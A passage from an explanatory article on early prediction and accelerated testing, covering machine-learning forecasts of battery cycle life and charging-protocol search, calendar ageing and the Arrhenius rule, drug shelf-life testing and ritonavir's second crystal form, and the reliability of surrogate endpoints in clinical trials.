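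The first test group included one cell that wore out unusually fast. The fullest model's average error was 14.1 per cent with that cell and 7.5 per cent without it. A manufacturer might care more about that cell than about the other 42, because early failures are more expensive. The final version of *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* gives an error of 9.1 per cent for the best models. It also reports an error of 4.9 per cent when using the first five cycles to sort cells into two groups by lifetime.

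### Searching 224 charging protocols in 16 days

A year later, many of the same researchers used early prediction to search for a way to charge the same model of cell to 80 per cent in ten minutes with as little damage as possible. *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (Attia, Grover and colleagues, 2020) considered 224 protocols, which differed in how much current they applied at each stage of charging.

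Their machine could test 48 cells at once, and a cell took about 40 days to wear out. Testing every protocol three times would have taken 14 batches, or 560 days. Instead, the team stopped each batch after 100 cycles, about four days, and predicted the lives of the cells with a model like Severson's. An algorithm used the predictions to choose the next batch. It gave each protocol a score:

score = μ + βσ

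Here μ is the protocol's estimated life, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and β sets how much weight the uncertainty gets. The algorithm picked the 48 protocols with the highest scores, so it tested both protocols with long estimated lives and protocols with uncertain estimates. It halved β after each round, which shifted the search towards the protocols with the longest estimated lives. Because similar protocols tend to give similar lives, each result improved the estimates for protocols like it, and the team never had to test 117 of the 224.

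The search took four batches and 16 days, which made it 35 times faster than the full programme. Early prediction and the choice of experiments contributed separately to this speedup.

| | Run each cell until it wears out | Stop after 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Test every protocol three times (14 batches) | 560 days | 56 days |
| Let the algorithm choose (4 batches) | 160 days | 16 days |

Early prediction made the work 10 times faster, and using an algorithm to choose the experiments made it 3.5 times faster. The second figure depends on the baseline. Testing every protocol once, with early prediction, would have taken five batches and 20 days. The algorithm saved only four days over that plan, but it made better use of its tests by repeating promising protocols and skipping poor ones.

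The four batches ran one after another. Early prediction accounts for most of the saving because it shortened the individual tests, which even a perfect algorithm could not have done.

The 16 days also exclude the time the earlier study spent wearing out the 41 cells whose data the team reused to train its predictor. Collecting that data first would have taken about 40 more days and reduced the overall speedup from 35 times to about 10. The same data could be used for many searches with the same kind of cell, but a new kind of cell might need new training data.

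To check the results, Attia and colleagues ran nine of the protocols to the end of life, with five cells each. The search had ranked them well, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The three it ranked highest lasted 895 cycles on average, compared with 728 for four protocols based on published designs, but the best of those four reached 870, so the gain over it was only about 3 per cent. Surprisingly, a nearly steady current worked best. Battery engineers usually recommend reducing the current as a cell charges, to avoid plating, but the researchers suspect that heat damaged these cells more than plating did.

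The predictor tended to overestimate how long the cells in this check would last. These cells had been stored longer than the training cells, and Attia and colleagues thought calendar ageing probably caused the overestimates. The error did little harm because it affected all the protocols, and the search only needed to rank them. It would matter more to a company setting the length of a warranty.

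### Predicting the life of new designs

In both studies, the training and test cells came from the same product line. A company developing a new battery has no worn-out cells of that design to train a model on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked on this harder problem with the battery maker Farasis in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*.

The model was trained on public data from three types of small cylindrical cell, with capacities of 1.1 to 3.5 ampere-hours, and tested on 123 flat pouch cells from Farasis, with capacities of 73 to 84 ampere-hours. The pouch cells came in eight types, some with very high-nickel positive electrodes. Farasis had cycled them under many different conditions, including realistic driving patterns.

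Raw voltage curves from such different cells are hard to compare, so the researchers fitted an electrochemical model to the first 50 cycles. The fit gave estimates of 14 physical quantities, such as how fast lithium moves through each electrode and the resistance of the film on the negative electrode. The starting value of each quantity and its change over the 50 cycles made 28 numbers, which mean the same thing in a small cylindrical cell and a large pouch cell. The researchers trained one model on the old cells to relate these numbers to cycle life. They trained a second model on the first one's predictions and used it to estimate the life of unbuilt cells from their operating conditions alone.

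The researchers sorted the 123 cells into 37 groups, each with a single design and set of cycling conditions, and predicted the average life of each group. They used early test data from 26 groups, about half of the cells, and predicted the life of those groups with an error of 7.1 per cent. The error was 7.4 per cent for the other 11 groups, which had no early tests. This second result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the selection method drew tested groups from within each cell type. The model already had estimates for similar cells and mostly had to predict how a design would last under different conditions.

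| | Trained on | Tested on | What was new | Result | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severson and colleagues | 41 small cells | 83 cells of the same model | The individual cells | 9.1% error | About 4 days instead of 40 |
| Attia and colleagues | The same 41 cells | 45 cells of the same model | The charging protocols | Rank correlation of 0.83 | 16 days instead of 560 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three types of small cylindrical cell | 123 large pouch cells | Materials, size and use | 7.2% error | 33 days instead of 1,333 |

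The errors in the first and last rows are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues predicted group averages, which are easier to predict than individual cells. When they used early data from all 123 cells to predict each one separately, the error was 9.1 per cent. They also defined end of life as 90 per cent of initial capacity, whereas Severson and colleagues used 80 per cent. Most of the small training cells had faded at a steady or slowing rate, while most of the pouch cells reached a knee. The method worked despite that difference, which is encouraging, but the predictions stopped before much of the steep decline that an owner would notice.

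### Steady laboratory cycling and stop-and-go driving

All three studies predicted how long a cell would last on a laboratory cycling machine. Laboratory cycling is already an accelerated test, because the machine charges and discharges the cell far more often than a driver would. Even a prediction that matches the laboratory result perfectly can therefore be wrong about how long the cell would last in a car.

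Suppose a battery loses 0.01 per cent of its capacity with each full cycle and 2 per cent a year from calendar ageing. A laboratory that runs five cycles a day completes 1,000 cycles in 200 days, and the battery loses 10 per cent from cycling and about 1 per cent from calendar ageing. A driver who uses 100 full cycles a year takes ten years to reach 1,000, and the battery loses 10 per cent from cycling and 20 per cent from calendar ageing. The laboratory has sped up cycle ageing 18 times but hasn't sped up calendar ageing, so it would attribute almost all the loss to cycling, which causes only a third of the loss in the car.

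The plutonium researchers warmed their samples so that repair kept pace with damage, but most battery laboratories have just cycled their batteries faster. Alexis Geslin, a Stanford researcher, said engineers had assumed cycling mattered much more than time. He thought this was mostly right for buses and delivery vans, which are nearly always in use or charging, but wrong for private cars.

Geslin and his colleagues also tested another laboratory habit, discharging cells at a constant current. Stanford University's *Existing EV batteries may last up to 40% longer than expected* (2024) reports that they tested 92 commercial cells for more than two years. Some cells discharged steadily, while others followed patterns based on real driving, with bursts of acceleration, braking that returned a little charge, and rests. The more realistic the pattern, the longer the cells lasted. The university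 reported a typical gain of about a third, and Tech Brew (2024) reported a maximum of 38 per cent.

DRIVEN Car Guide's *Harder, better, faster, longer?* reports approximately how many cycles a cell took to fall to 85 per cent at each of two average discharge rates.

| Average rate | Constant current | Driving pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Empties the cell in 2 hours | Under 1,400 cycles | Over 1,600 cycles |
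| Empties the cell in 10 hours | Just under 1,000 cycles | About 1,250 cycles |

The slower discharge looks worse in both columns, although it is a gentler way to use a battery. The slowly discharged cells managed fewer cycles but lasted far longer on the calendar, which a comparison by cycle count alone would miss. Discharging a cell 1,000 times at ten hours each takes 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, while 1,400 discharges of two hours take less than four months. Calendar ageing therefore had more time to act during each slow cycle.

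Testing at constant current makes batteries look worse than they are, while rapid cycling makes them look better by leaving out much of the calendar ageing that happens in a parked car. These errors might partly cancel for a given battery, but not reliably. Geslin's tests corrected the first error more fully than the second, because two years is much less than the life of a car. The results are good evidence that batteries last for more cycles in realistic use, but weaker evidence of how many years they will last.

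The shape of the charging current also affects how long a battery lasts. In *Extending battery lifetime by pulsed charging* (2026), researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden varied the frequency and length of the pulses and found that batteries charged this way could lose substantially less capacity than those charged with constant current. Attia's search could not have found this improvement because all 224 of its protocols used steps of constant current, but Attia's team did suggest pulsed charging as a possible next use for the method.

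### Why ageing doesn't double every 10 °C

Laboratories usually speed up calendar ageing by storing cells somewhere hot, because using a battery more doesn't accelerate it. Many engineers convert the results with a rule of thumb that the rate of ageing doubles with every 10 °C rise. The rule approximates the Arrhenius formula, but for any given temperature range it is right at only one activation energy. Between 25 and 35 °C, that energy is about 0.55 eV. The table shows the effect of other values.

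| Activation energy | Speedup from 25 to 35 °C | Speedup from 25 to 60 °C | What six months at 60 °C stand for at 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 years |
| 0.5 eV | 1.9 | 7.7 | 3.9 years |
| 0.7 eV | 2.4 | 17.5 | 8.8 years |
| 10 °C rule | 2 | 11.3 | 5.7 years |

An engineer using the rule could overestimate the storage life by a factor of more than three or underestimate it by a third. Even at 0.55 eV, the rule fails at higher temperatures because each additional 10 °C has a smaller effect than the last.

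The rule also assumes that a cooler battery always ages more slowly. That is usually true in storage, but charging a cold battery can plate lithium onto the negative electrode, so below a certain temperature, cycling does more damage as the battery gets colder. At high temperatures, other reactions interfere. Xiamen University describes a study of iron-phosphate cells in which hot storage greatly sped up the breakdown of the electrolyte, the liquid that carries the ions. The breakdown products made the film on the negative electrode grow too thick, and the cells lost capacity quickly.

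### Thirteen years in storage

Few researchers have stored batteries at room temperature for long enough to check such predictions. *A decade of insights* (Lam, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 232 commercial cells of eight types from five manufacturers, stored half or fully charged at temperatures from 24 to 85 °C, some for more than 13 years. The oldest cells were stored only at 24 °C, so the comparisons between hot and cool storage cover about nine years at most.

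For one type of Panasonic cell, stored half charged, the researchers fitted the Arrhenius formula to the results at 45 and 60 °C and used it to predict the life at 24 °C. They predicted that the cell would fall to 90 per cent of its capacity in 128 weeks, but the real cells took 231 weeks. Predictions for one of the iron-phosphate types came closest to the real-time data, but the researchers found significant errors under most of the conditions they checked.

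This error is in the opposite direction from the errors for neoprene and steel. Competing reactions usually make the predicted lifetime too long, so they can't be the whole explanation. Lam and colleagues suggest that the activation energy may change with temperature, or that the main form of damage may change over time. Some of these cells also reached knees while idle. A knee is a problem for any single acceleration factor because heat then changes the shape of the decline as well as its speed.

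Predicting later ages from earlier ones is just as uncertain. In the standard theory, the film on the negative electrode slows its own growth as it thickens, so the loss grows with the square root of time:

loss = a × tᵇ, with b = 0.5

If capacity loss grows as time to the power b, and b is 0.5, a battery that loses 3 per cent of its capacity in its first year would take about 11 years to lose 10 per cent. But Lam and colleagues cite a study in which b was close to 0.5 over the first 220 days and as high as 0.78 by day 420. With b at 0.78, the same battery would lose 10 per cent in less than five years.

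Cui, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Calendar Aging Across Commercial Lithium-Ion Cell Chemistries*, used the same collection of cells to see whether machine learning could do better. Their model used a cell's first 2 per cent of capacity loss to predict the rest of its decline to 90 per cent capacity. They tested it on cells, then a storage temperature, and finally a cell type that they had left out of the training data. In the first test, the model and two simpler ones all predicted the end of life accurately, but the model predicted the path of the decline better than either. They described its accuracy across cell types as "reasonable".

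This approach saves less time than early prediction does for cycling. If the loss follows the square root of time, a cell loses its first 2 per cent in 4 per cent of the time it takes to lose 10 per cent. If the loss is steady, it takes 20 per cent of the time. For the Panasonic cells that lasted 231 weeks, the wait for the first 2 per cent would be between 9 and 46 weeks. Early data can also be misleading. In a five-year study that Lam and colleagues cite, the part of the negative electrode that extends beyond the positive one distorted the measured loss for about a year before a steady trend emerged. A model trained on only the first few months of data might have learned mostly that temporary effect.

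## Medicines: shelf life and effects in patients

A stored medicine deteriorates much as a stored battery does, and drug companies use heat to predict how long it will keep. They also have to predict whether the drug will help patients, sometimes many years later, and heat is no use for that. A trial of ritonavir, an HIV drug that Abbott Laboratories launched in 1996, showed within months that it worked in very ill patients. But tests of the capsules did not predict a change that forced Abbott to withdraw them in 1998.

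### Six months at 40 °C

Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan, the United States and elsewhere agree on stability tests through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). González-González, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Drug Stability*, describe the usual programme. A company keeps some samples for at least 12 months at 25 °C and 60 per cent humidity, or at 30 °C and 65 per cent, and others for six months at 40 °C and 75 per cent. It measures how much of the drug remains, what the rest has turned into, and how quickly a tablet or capsule dissolves.

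The six months at 40 °C help determine how far the company may extrapolate from its real-time data, but they don't set the shelf life. In April 2025 ICH published a draft revision of its Q1 rules, with strict limits for drugs that barely change in either test. The shelf life of a drug kept at room temperature can be up to twice the period covered by real-time data, but no more than 12 months longer. For a refrigerated drug, the limits are one and a half times and six months.

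| Real-time data | Longest shelf life at room temperature | Longest shelf life in a refrigerator |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 months | 18 months |
| 18 months | 30 months | 24 months |
| 24 months | 36 months | 30 months |
| 36 months | 48 months | 42 months |

LED makers, by comparison, may extrapolate to six times the length of their tests. Under the draft, companies should also confirm any extrapolated shelf life with longer real-time data as the data become available.

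A drug that changes noticeably also needs a statistical analysis. In one of the draft's examples, a drug must keep between 95 and 105 per cent of the amount on its label. The company fits a straight line to 12 months of measurements and calculates 95 per cent confidence limits around it. The lower limit reaches 95 per cent of the label amount at 30 months, which supports the 24-month shelf life that the company can claim. If batches differ too much to combine, the worst batch sets the shelf life.

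These limits apply to drugs made by chemical synthesis. According to the draft, the same approach is unsuitable for biological drugs, such as antibodies, because they degrade in different ways. Heat can unfold a protein that would keep its shape for years in a refrigerator.

ICH published the final version of Q1 on 26 November 2026. GMP-Verlag's *The Draft ICH Q1 Guideline* says Q1 replaces a series of older guidelines. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports several changes from the draft, so the final limits may differ in detail.

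### Adding humidity to the Arrhenius formula

To avoid a six-month wait for each tablet recipe they are considering, many companies now use a faster method. They expose unpackaged samples to various combinations of temperature (40 to 90 °C) and humidity (10 to 90 per cent) for three or four weeks. A salt solution in a sealed container holds the humidity steady, and the container can be a jam jar, according to González-González and colleagues.

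The results go into a version of the Arrhenius formula with an extra term for moisture:

ln k = ln A − Eₐ/RT + B × RH

Here k is the rate of degradation, A sets the overall pace, RH is the relative humidity in per cent, and B is the drug's sensitivity to humidity. If B is 0.04, raising the humidity from 60 to 75 per cent makes the drug degrade 1.8 times as fast. Peck's relationship for electronics uses a power of the humidity instead of an exponential.

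With B at 0.04, the formula gives these equivalents for storage at 25 °C and 60 per cent humidity:

| Activation energy | Six months at 40 °C and 75% humidity | One week at 70 °C and 75% humidity |
|---|---|---|
| 80 kJ per mole | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 100 kJ per mole | 6.3 years | 6.9 years |
| 120 kJ per mole | 9.3 years | 20 years |

By this formula, the standard six-month test represents at least four years in every row, but the rules let it add no more than 12 months to a drug's shelf life because the formula covers only the reactions that the company has measured. The time represented by the week at 70 °C depends even more heavily on the activation energy, so companies test at least five combinations of temperature and humidity to estimate both Eₐ and B.

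They also adjust the length of each test. The usual programme measures samples at fixed times, so a hot sample has degraded much further than a cool one. The faster method tests each sample until it has degraded by about the same amount, close to the legal limit, and compares how long each took. The degradation can then follow a curve of any shape, as long as the shape is the same at every temperature and humidity, as in the scale-accelerated model.

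Modhave, Vrielynck and Roeleveld (2024), in *Assessing Drug Product Shelf Life Using the Accelerated Stability Assessment Program*, checked a five-week test of this kind against a year of real-time data. They tested an experimental capsule that oxidises in storage at 50 to 70 °C. Surprisingly, it degraded more in dry conditions than in humid ones. Simple formulas for the course of the reaction fitted the data poorly, so they used one based on diffusion. In bottles at 25 °C, the main breakdown product was undetectable at six months and reached 0.07 per cent at 12 months, well below the limit of 0.20 per cent.

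The researchers considered the prediction verified, but the check was undemanding because the capsule had used up only about a third of its allowance, and nobody had yet seen when it would fail. The six-month result is also slightly odd. In simple diffusion, the amount grows with the square root of time, so 0.07 per cent at 12 months implies about 0.05 per cent at six, but the laboratory found less than 0.02 per cent, its detection limit. Such tiny amounts are hard to measure, so the discrepancy may mean nothing, but it could also mean that degradation in the bottle was speeding up.

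Other checks have gone well. A three-week test of bacitracin, a peptide antibiotic, agreed with long-term data at 30 and 40 °C. *Accelerated Predictive Stability Testing* used the method to identify the two impurities that would limit the shelf life of carfilzomib, an injectable cancer drug. But González-González and colleagues acknowledge that fast and conventional tests don't always agree. They report that regulators increasingly consider the fast tests, especially for drugs in early trials. ICH's draft allows such models to support a shelf life but not to replace long-term studies.

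The method works best for chemical reactions. Physical changes, such as a tablet softening or a drug crystallising, often don't follow the Arrhenius formula. Ritonavir's failure was a physical change of this kind. Testers also have to stay below the drug's melting point, since testing a melted sample reveals little about how a solid one behaves.

### Ritonavir's second crystal form

The molecules of many drugs can pack into more than one kind of crystal. These forms, called polymorphs, can differ greatly in how well they dissolve. *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* recounts that Abbott knew of only one form of ritonavir when it launched the drug. In 1998 a different form, Form II, began to precipitate inside the capsules. *Polymorph Impact on the Bioavailability and Stability of Poorly Soluble Drugs* reports that Form II was about half as soluble as the original, Form I. The capsules failed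 their dissolution tests, and Abbott had to withdraw them because patients would have absorbed less of the drug.

Abbott couldn't simply go back to making Form I. *Molecular, Solid-State and Surface Structures of the Conformational Polymorphic Forms of Ritonavir* describes how plants that had made Form I for years could now crystallise only Form II. Tiny crystals of Form II act as seeds, and they are very hard to remove once they have entered a building. Some people suspected that a visitor who had been near Form II could carry it into a clean laboratory. Abbott eventually reformulated the capsules with an oily liquid.

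Form II was always the more stable form. *The Relevance of Crystal Forms in the Pharmaceutical Field* explains that the two forms have no transition point, which is a temperature where one form replaces the other as the more stable. Heating the drug past some threshold would therefore not have revealed Form II. Form I had persisted because nucleation, the formation of the first crystal of Form II, was difficult.

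To nucleate, enough molecules must come together in the right arrangement at the same moment. Smaller clusters fall apart, so there is an energy barrier to overcome. In the standard theory of crystals growing from a solution, the height of that barrier is:

barrier = c / (T × ln S)²

Here c is a constant for a given crystal and liquid, T is the temperature, and S is the supersaturation, which is the amount of dissolved drug divided by the amount that could stay dissolved beside the crystal. The chance of nucleation falls exponentially as the barrier rises.

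Heat makes molecules move faster, which helps them to nucleate, but it usually also makes the drug more soluble, which lowers S. Suppose a solution at 25 °C contains four times as much dissolved drug as it would at equilibrium with Form II, and warming it to 40 °C doubles the solubility. S falls from 4 to 2, and the barrier to nucleation becomes nearly four times as high. Crystals of Form II would then be much less likely to appear in the oven than on a pharmacy shelf. In another solution, heat might have the opposite effect, and a company that had never seen Form II could not know which case applied.

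The problem is worse when nucleation is rare. If one capsule in a million nucleated each year, a test of 1,000 capsules for two years would have a 0.2 per cent chance of detecting it, while a company selling ten million a year could expect several cases. A small sample is enough to measure an ordinary chemical reaction, which goes on in every capsule at once, but nucleation can happen in a single capsule or vessel and then spread by seeding. Impurities can also trigger nucleation, so a small change in manufacturing might make it more or less likely.

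Companies can look for hidden crystal forms directly. Later screening found five forms of ritonavir in all. Sacchi, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance*, showed that grinding the drug in a ball mill readily produces Form II, and can recover Form I, if the solvent and milling time are right. Like a highly accelerated life test, grinding reveals a weakness but doesn't predict when it would appear in normal use. These researchers also already knew that Form II existed. If a company ground a new drug and found no other form, it still couldn't rule one out.

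### What a surrogate endpoint has to capture

Doctors can't speed up an illness as engineers speed up corrosion. The closest they can come is to run a trial in people who are already very ill, which takes fewer patients and less time to show a difference. In *Randomised Placebo-Controlled Trial of Ritonavir in Advanced HIV-1 Disease*, Cameron, Heath-Chiozzi and colleagues (1998) added ritonavir or a placebo to the treatment of 1,090 patients whose immune systems had almost collapsed. After about seven months, 37.5 per cent of the placebo group had died or developed a new AIDS-related illness, compared with 21.9 per cent of those on ritonavir.

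Most diseases progress too slowly for this, so researchers rely on surrogate endpoints, which are early indicators of a patient's outcome. For example, they might use blood pressure to predict strokes or tumour size to predict survival.

A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that amounts to this:

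P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once doctors know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning whether the patient took the drug should not change their estimate of the outcome. This holds only if the surrogate captures the drug's whole effect on the outcome, including harms.

Suppose 10 per cent of patients with a high level of some substance in their blood die each year, compared with 5 per cent of those with a low level. From these figures, we would expect a drug that moves every patient from high to low to halve deaths. But if the drug also causes fatal bleeding in 6 per cent of patients, about 11 per cent will die. The blood test would still separate high-risk from low-risk patients within each group, so the correlation would remain as strong as before. The drug might also lower the substance without affecting the disease that produced it, in which case it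 would not prevent any deaths.

Checking the criterion means running trials until the real outcome is known, a wait the surrogate was supposed to avoid. One good trial isn't enough, because the next drug may have different side effects. Statisticians therefore prefer to collect many trials and check whether the drugs that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most.

### Heart-rhythm drugs that increased deaths

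People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, reasonably assuming that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption.

The trial was an unusually clean test of the surrogate. Every patient first tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed could enter the main comparison. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to the drug or a placebo. If suppressing the beats prevented deaths, these patients should have benefited.

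The trial's safety board stopped the use of the drugs encainide and flecainide in April 1989. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) gave the full results, with an average follow-up of ten months, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
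| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs had raised the death rate from 3.5 to 8.3 per cent. They slow the heart's electrical signals, which suppresses extra beats but can also trigger a fatal rhythm, particularly where the heart muscle is short of blood. Suppressing the extra beats did not repair the heart damage they indicated.

A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial because it had looked safer. In the first two weeks of the next phase, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it. The researchers later stopped that phase too.

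No doctor could have seen this harm in an individual patient, because people with damaged hearts were dying anyway. Revealing it required a large placebo-controlled trial. The trial was fairly quick, but it was delayed for years because doctors trusted the surrogate and nobody ran such a trial.

### Torcetrapib and the two kinds of cholesterol

Pfizer's torcetrapib looked more likely to succeed because it improved two surrogates at once. LDL and HDL are particles that carry cholesterol in the blood. People with more LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer. Torcetrapib blocks a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles, so it raises HDL and lowers LDL.

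*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of torcetrapib in 15,067 people already taking a statin, the standard drug for lowering LDL. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72 per cent and lowered LDL by 25 per cent. But 93 people taking it died, compared with 59 taking the statin alone, and major cardiovascular events were 25 per cent more common with torcetrapib. Pfizer ended the trial in December 2006, well before its planned finish.

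The surrogates had predicted the opposite. The patients' LDL started at about 2 millimoles per litre, so a 25 per cent cut was about 0.5. Going by the statin trials, that should have prevented around 12 per cent of major events, before counting any benefit from HDL.

Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure by an average of 5.4 millimetres of mercury and increased the level of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. These effects are unrelated to either kind of cholesterol and may explain some of the harm. Researchers had seen the rise in blood pressure in earlier trials, but nobody could predict whether it would outweigh the benefit.

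Later drugs of the same type did not have these side effects, which allowed a fairer test of HDL. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL and lowered LDL by about 30 per cent, yet it prevented no events in a trial of 12,092 people that ran for a little over two years. Anacetrapib reduced major coronary events by 9 per cent in a trial of 30,449 people that lasted about four years. But it also lowered the harmful kinds of cholesterol by about 0.4 millimoles per litre. Based on the statin trials, that change alone would be expected to give a benefit of roughly the same size, so doubling HDL seems to have added little or nothing.

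Genetic studies had already cast doubt on whether raising HDL prevents heart attacks. Some people inherit a gene variant that raises HDL without changing LDL, and in 2012 Voight and colleagues found that these people have heart attacks about as often as anyone else. Low HDL often accompanies obesity, diabetes and smoking, which may explain why it predicts heart disease so well.

### Why LDL and viral load have held up

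LDL passed the same genetic test. *Sequence Variations in PCSK9, Low LDL, and Protection against Coronary Heart Disease* (Cohen, Boerwinkle and colleagues, 2006) found that Black Americans with inherited mutations that lowered their LDL by 28 per cent had 88 per cent less coronary heart disease than people without the mutations. This was in effect a lifelong experiment, which no company could run. The protection was much larger than a statin gives for a similar reduction, probably because it starts at birth.

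Randomised trials gave the same result. In the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study of 1994, 4,444 patients with heart disease took a statin or a placebo for about five years. The statin lowered LDL by 35 per cent, and 8 per cent of the patients taking it died, compared with 12 per cent of those on placebo. By 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration had combined 26 statin trials with about 170,000 people. Each reduction in LDL of 1 millimole per litre prevented about a fifth of major vascular events, and larger reductions prevented more. Drugs that lower LDL in other ways, such as ezetimibe and evolocumab, later reduced events too.

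So a company with a new statin could be fairly confident about what a given drop in LDL would do. Torcetrapib and evacetrapib show that this confidence doesn't automatically extend to a drug with a new mechanism. Evacetrapib's failure is harder to explain than torcetrapib's. The evacetrapib trial may have been too short, since lowering LDL does less in the first year than later.

HIV researchers also had to learn which surrogate to trust. They first relied on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The Concorde trial, published in 1994, gave the drug zidovudine to 1,749 people without symptoms, either immediately or only once they became ill. Early treatment kept CD4 counts higher for years. But after three years, 92 per cent of the early group and 94 per cent of the others were alive, and about 18 per cent of each group had developed AIDS or died.

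The amount of virus in the blood, or viral load, proved more reliable. *Prognosis in HIV-1 Infection Predicted by the Quantity of Virus in Plasma* (Mellors, Rinaldo and colleagues, 1996) reports that, in 180 men followed for more than ten years, viral load predicted AIDS and death better than CD4 counts did. When drug combinations that included ritonavir or similar drugs reduced the virus to very low levels and kept it there, deaths fell sharply. By the end of the 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted viral load as a basis for full approval. Trials of new HIV drugs now commonly count how many patients have no detectable virus after 48 weeks.

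Viral load works well as a surrogate because the virus causes the disease, and a drug that stops it from multiplying removes the cause. HIV researchers could also check the surrogate quickly, because patients with advanced AIDS were so ill that trials like ritonavir's could measure deaths and viral load within the same year. The same check would have taken far longer for a disease that takes 20 years to kill. Viral load doesn't measure a drug's other effects, so companies still have to watch separately for damage to the liver, heart or bones.

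### Cancer drugs approved early

The HIV epidemic also led the FDA to create accelerated approval in 1992, which allows a drug for a serious disease to go on sale if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Most of these approvals now go to cancer drugs, usually because tumours shrank in enough patients or patients went longer before their cancer grew.

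Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed up these decisions in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. They looked at 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up, and counted each use of a drug separately. A drug counted as beneficial only if it helped patients live longer or improved their quality of life.

| Result after more than five years | Approvals (of 46) |
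|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial showed a benefit | 20 (43%) |
| FDA converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) |
| Company withdrew that use of the drug | 10 (22%) |
| Still undecided | 7 (15%) |

The FDA converted more approvals than had a proven benefit because it often accepted another surrogate as confirmation. Of the conversions the researchers found up to 2023, only 40 per cent were based on longer survival, and a slightly larger share were based on the time before the cancer grew.

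The other 57 per cent of the drugs may still work. Some trials had not finished, and others were too small to detect a modest gain. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides a difference in survival. But leaving out the seven undecided cases raises the share with a proven benefit only to about half.

Bevacizumab's approval for breast cancer shows how a surrogate can look convincing at first. In the trial behind the FDA's 2008 decision, adding the drug to chemotherapy doubled the time before the cancer grew, from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Women who took it lived a median of 26.7 months, compared with 25.2 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Later trials found a much smaller delay in growth and again no clear gain in survival. The drug can cause serious bleeding and high blood pressure, and the FDA withdrew this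 approval in 2011.

In *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology*, Prasad, Kim and colleagues (2015) reviewed how well surrogate end points correlate with survival across cancer trials. About half of the 65 correlations they found were weak, and fewer than a quarter were strong. The strength varies with the type of cancer and the type of drug, so a surrogate that works for one may fail for another.

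Surrogates also save less time than one might expect. In 2019 Chen and colleagues estimated that using them instead of survival shortened the development of a cancer drug by about 11 months, or 12 per cent. Recruiting patients takes a long time whatever the trial measures, and in aggressive cancers survival doesn't take much longer to measure than tumour growth. The saving would be far greater for a slow disease, but a wrong surrogate would also go undetected for longer.

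### Clocks for biological age

Drugs for ageing are the slowest to test. Showing that one keeps healthy 50-year-olds well for longer might take decades, so researchers would like a surrogate that responds within a year or two. The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical tags on their DNA. These tags, called methyl groups, help control which genes are active, and their pattern changes with age.

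The early clocks estimated a person's age in years. Later ones try to measure health more directly. GrimAge predicts time to death, using blood proteins and smoking history. DunedinPACE estimates how fast a person is ageing now. It was built by tracking how 19 measures of health, such as kidney function and gum disease, worsened over two decades in about 1,000 New Zealanders born within a year of each other. People with worse scores on these clocks tend to fall ill and die sooner, but HDL levels and extra heartbeats also predicted deaths, and prediction alone doesn't show that a treatment that improves the score will prolong life.

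*Reversal of Epigenetic Aging and Immunosenescent Trends in Humans* (Fahy, Brooke and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known early trial to report a lower epigenetic age after treatment. Only nine men took part, receiving growth hormone and two other drugs for a year. The researchers estimated that the men's epigenetic age ended up about 2.5 years lower than it would have been without treatment. The trial had no control group, so this estimate depended on an assumption about how the men would otherwise have aged.

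CALERIE was a much better test. About 220 healthy adults were asked either to cut their calories by a quarter for two years or to eat as usual, and the first group managed a cut of about 12 per cent. Waziry, Ryan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Effect of Long-Term Caloric Restriction on DNA Methylation Measures of Biological Aging* that this slowed ageing by 2 to 3 per cent as measured by DunedinPACE, but had no significant effect on two other clocks, GrimAge and PhenoAge. Columbia University said in its announcement that in other studies a slowing of this size corresponded to a 10 to 15 per cent lower risk of death. That comparison assumes that slowing the clock by eating less lowers the risk as much as having a slower clock to begin with, which researchers would have to prove to meet the Prentice criterion.

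In DO-HEALTH, a European trial, people aged 70 and over took omega-3, vitamin D, both or neither for three years, and some also did an exercise programme. Bischoff-Ferrari, Gängler and colleagues (2025) measured the clocks of 777 participants. Omega-3 slowed three of the clocks, and the changes across the treatments amounted to about three or four months of ageing over the three years. In the main results from all 2,157 participants, published in 2020, none of the treatments significantly improved blood pressure, memory, leg function, or the rate of fractures or infections.

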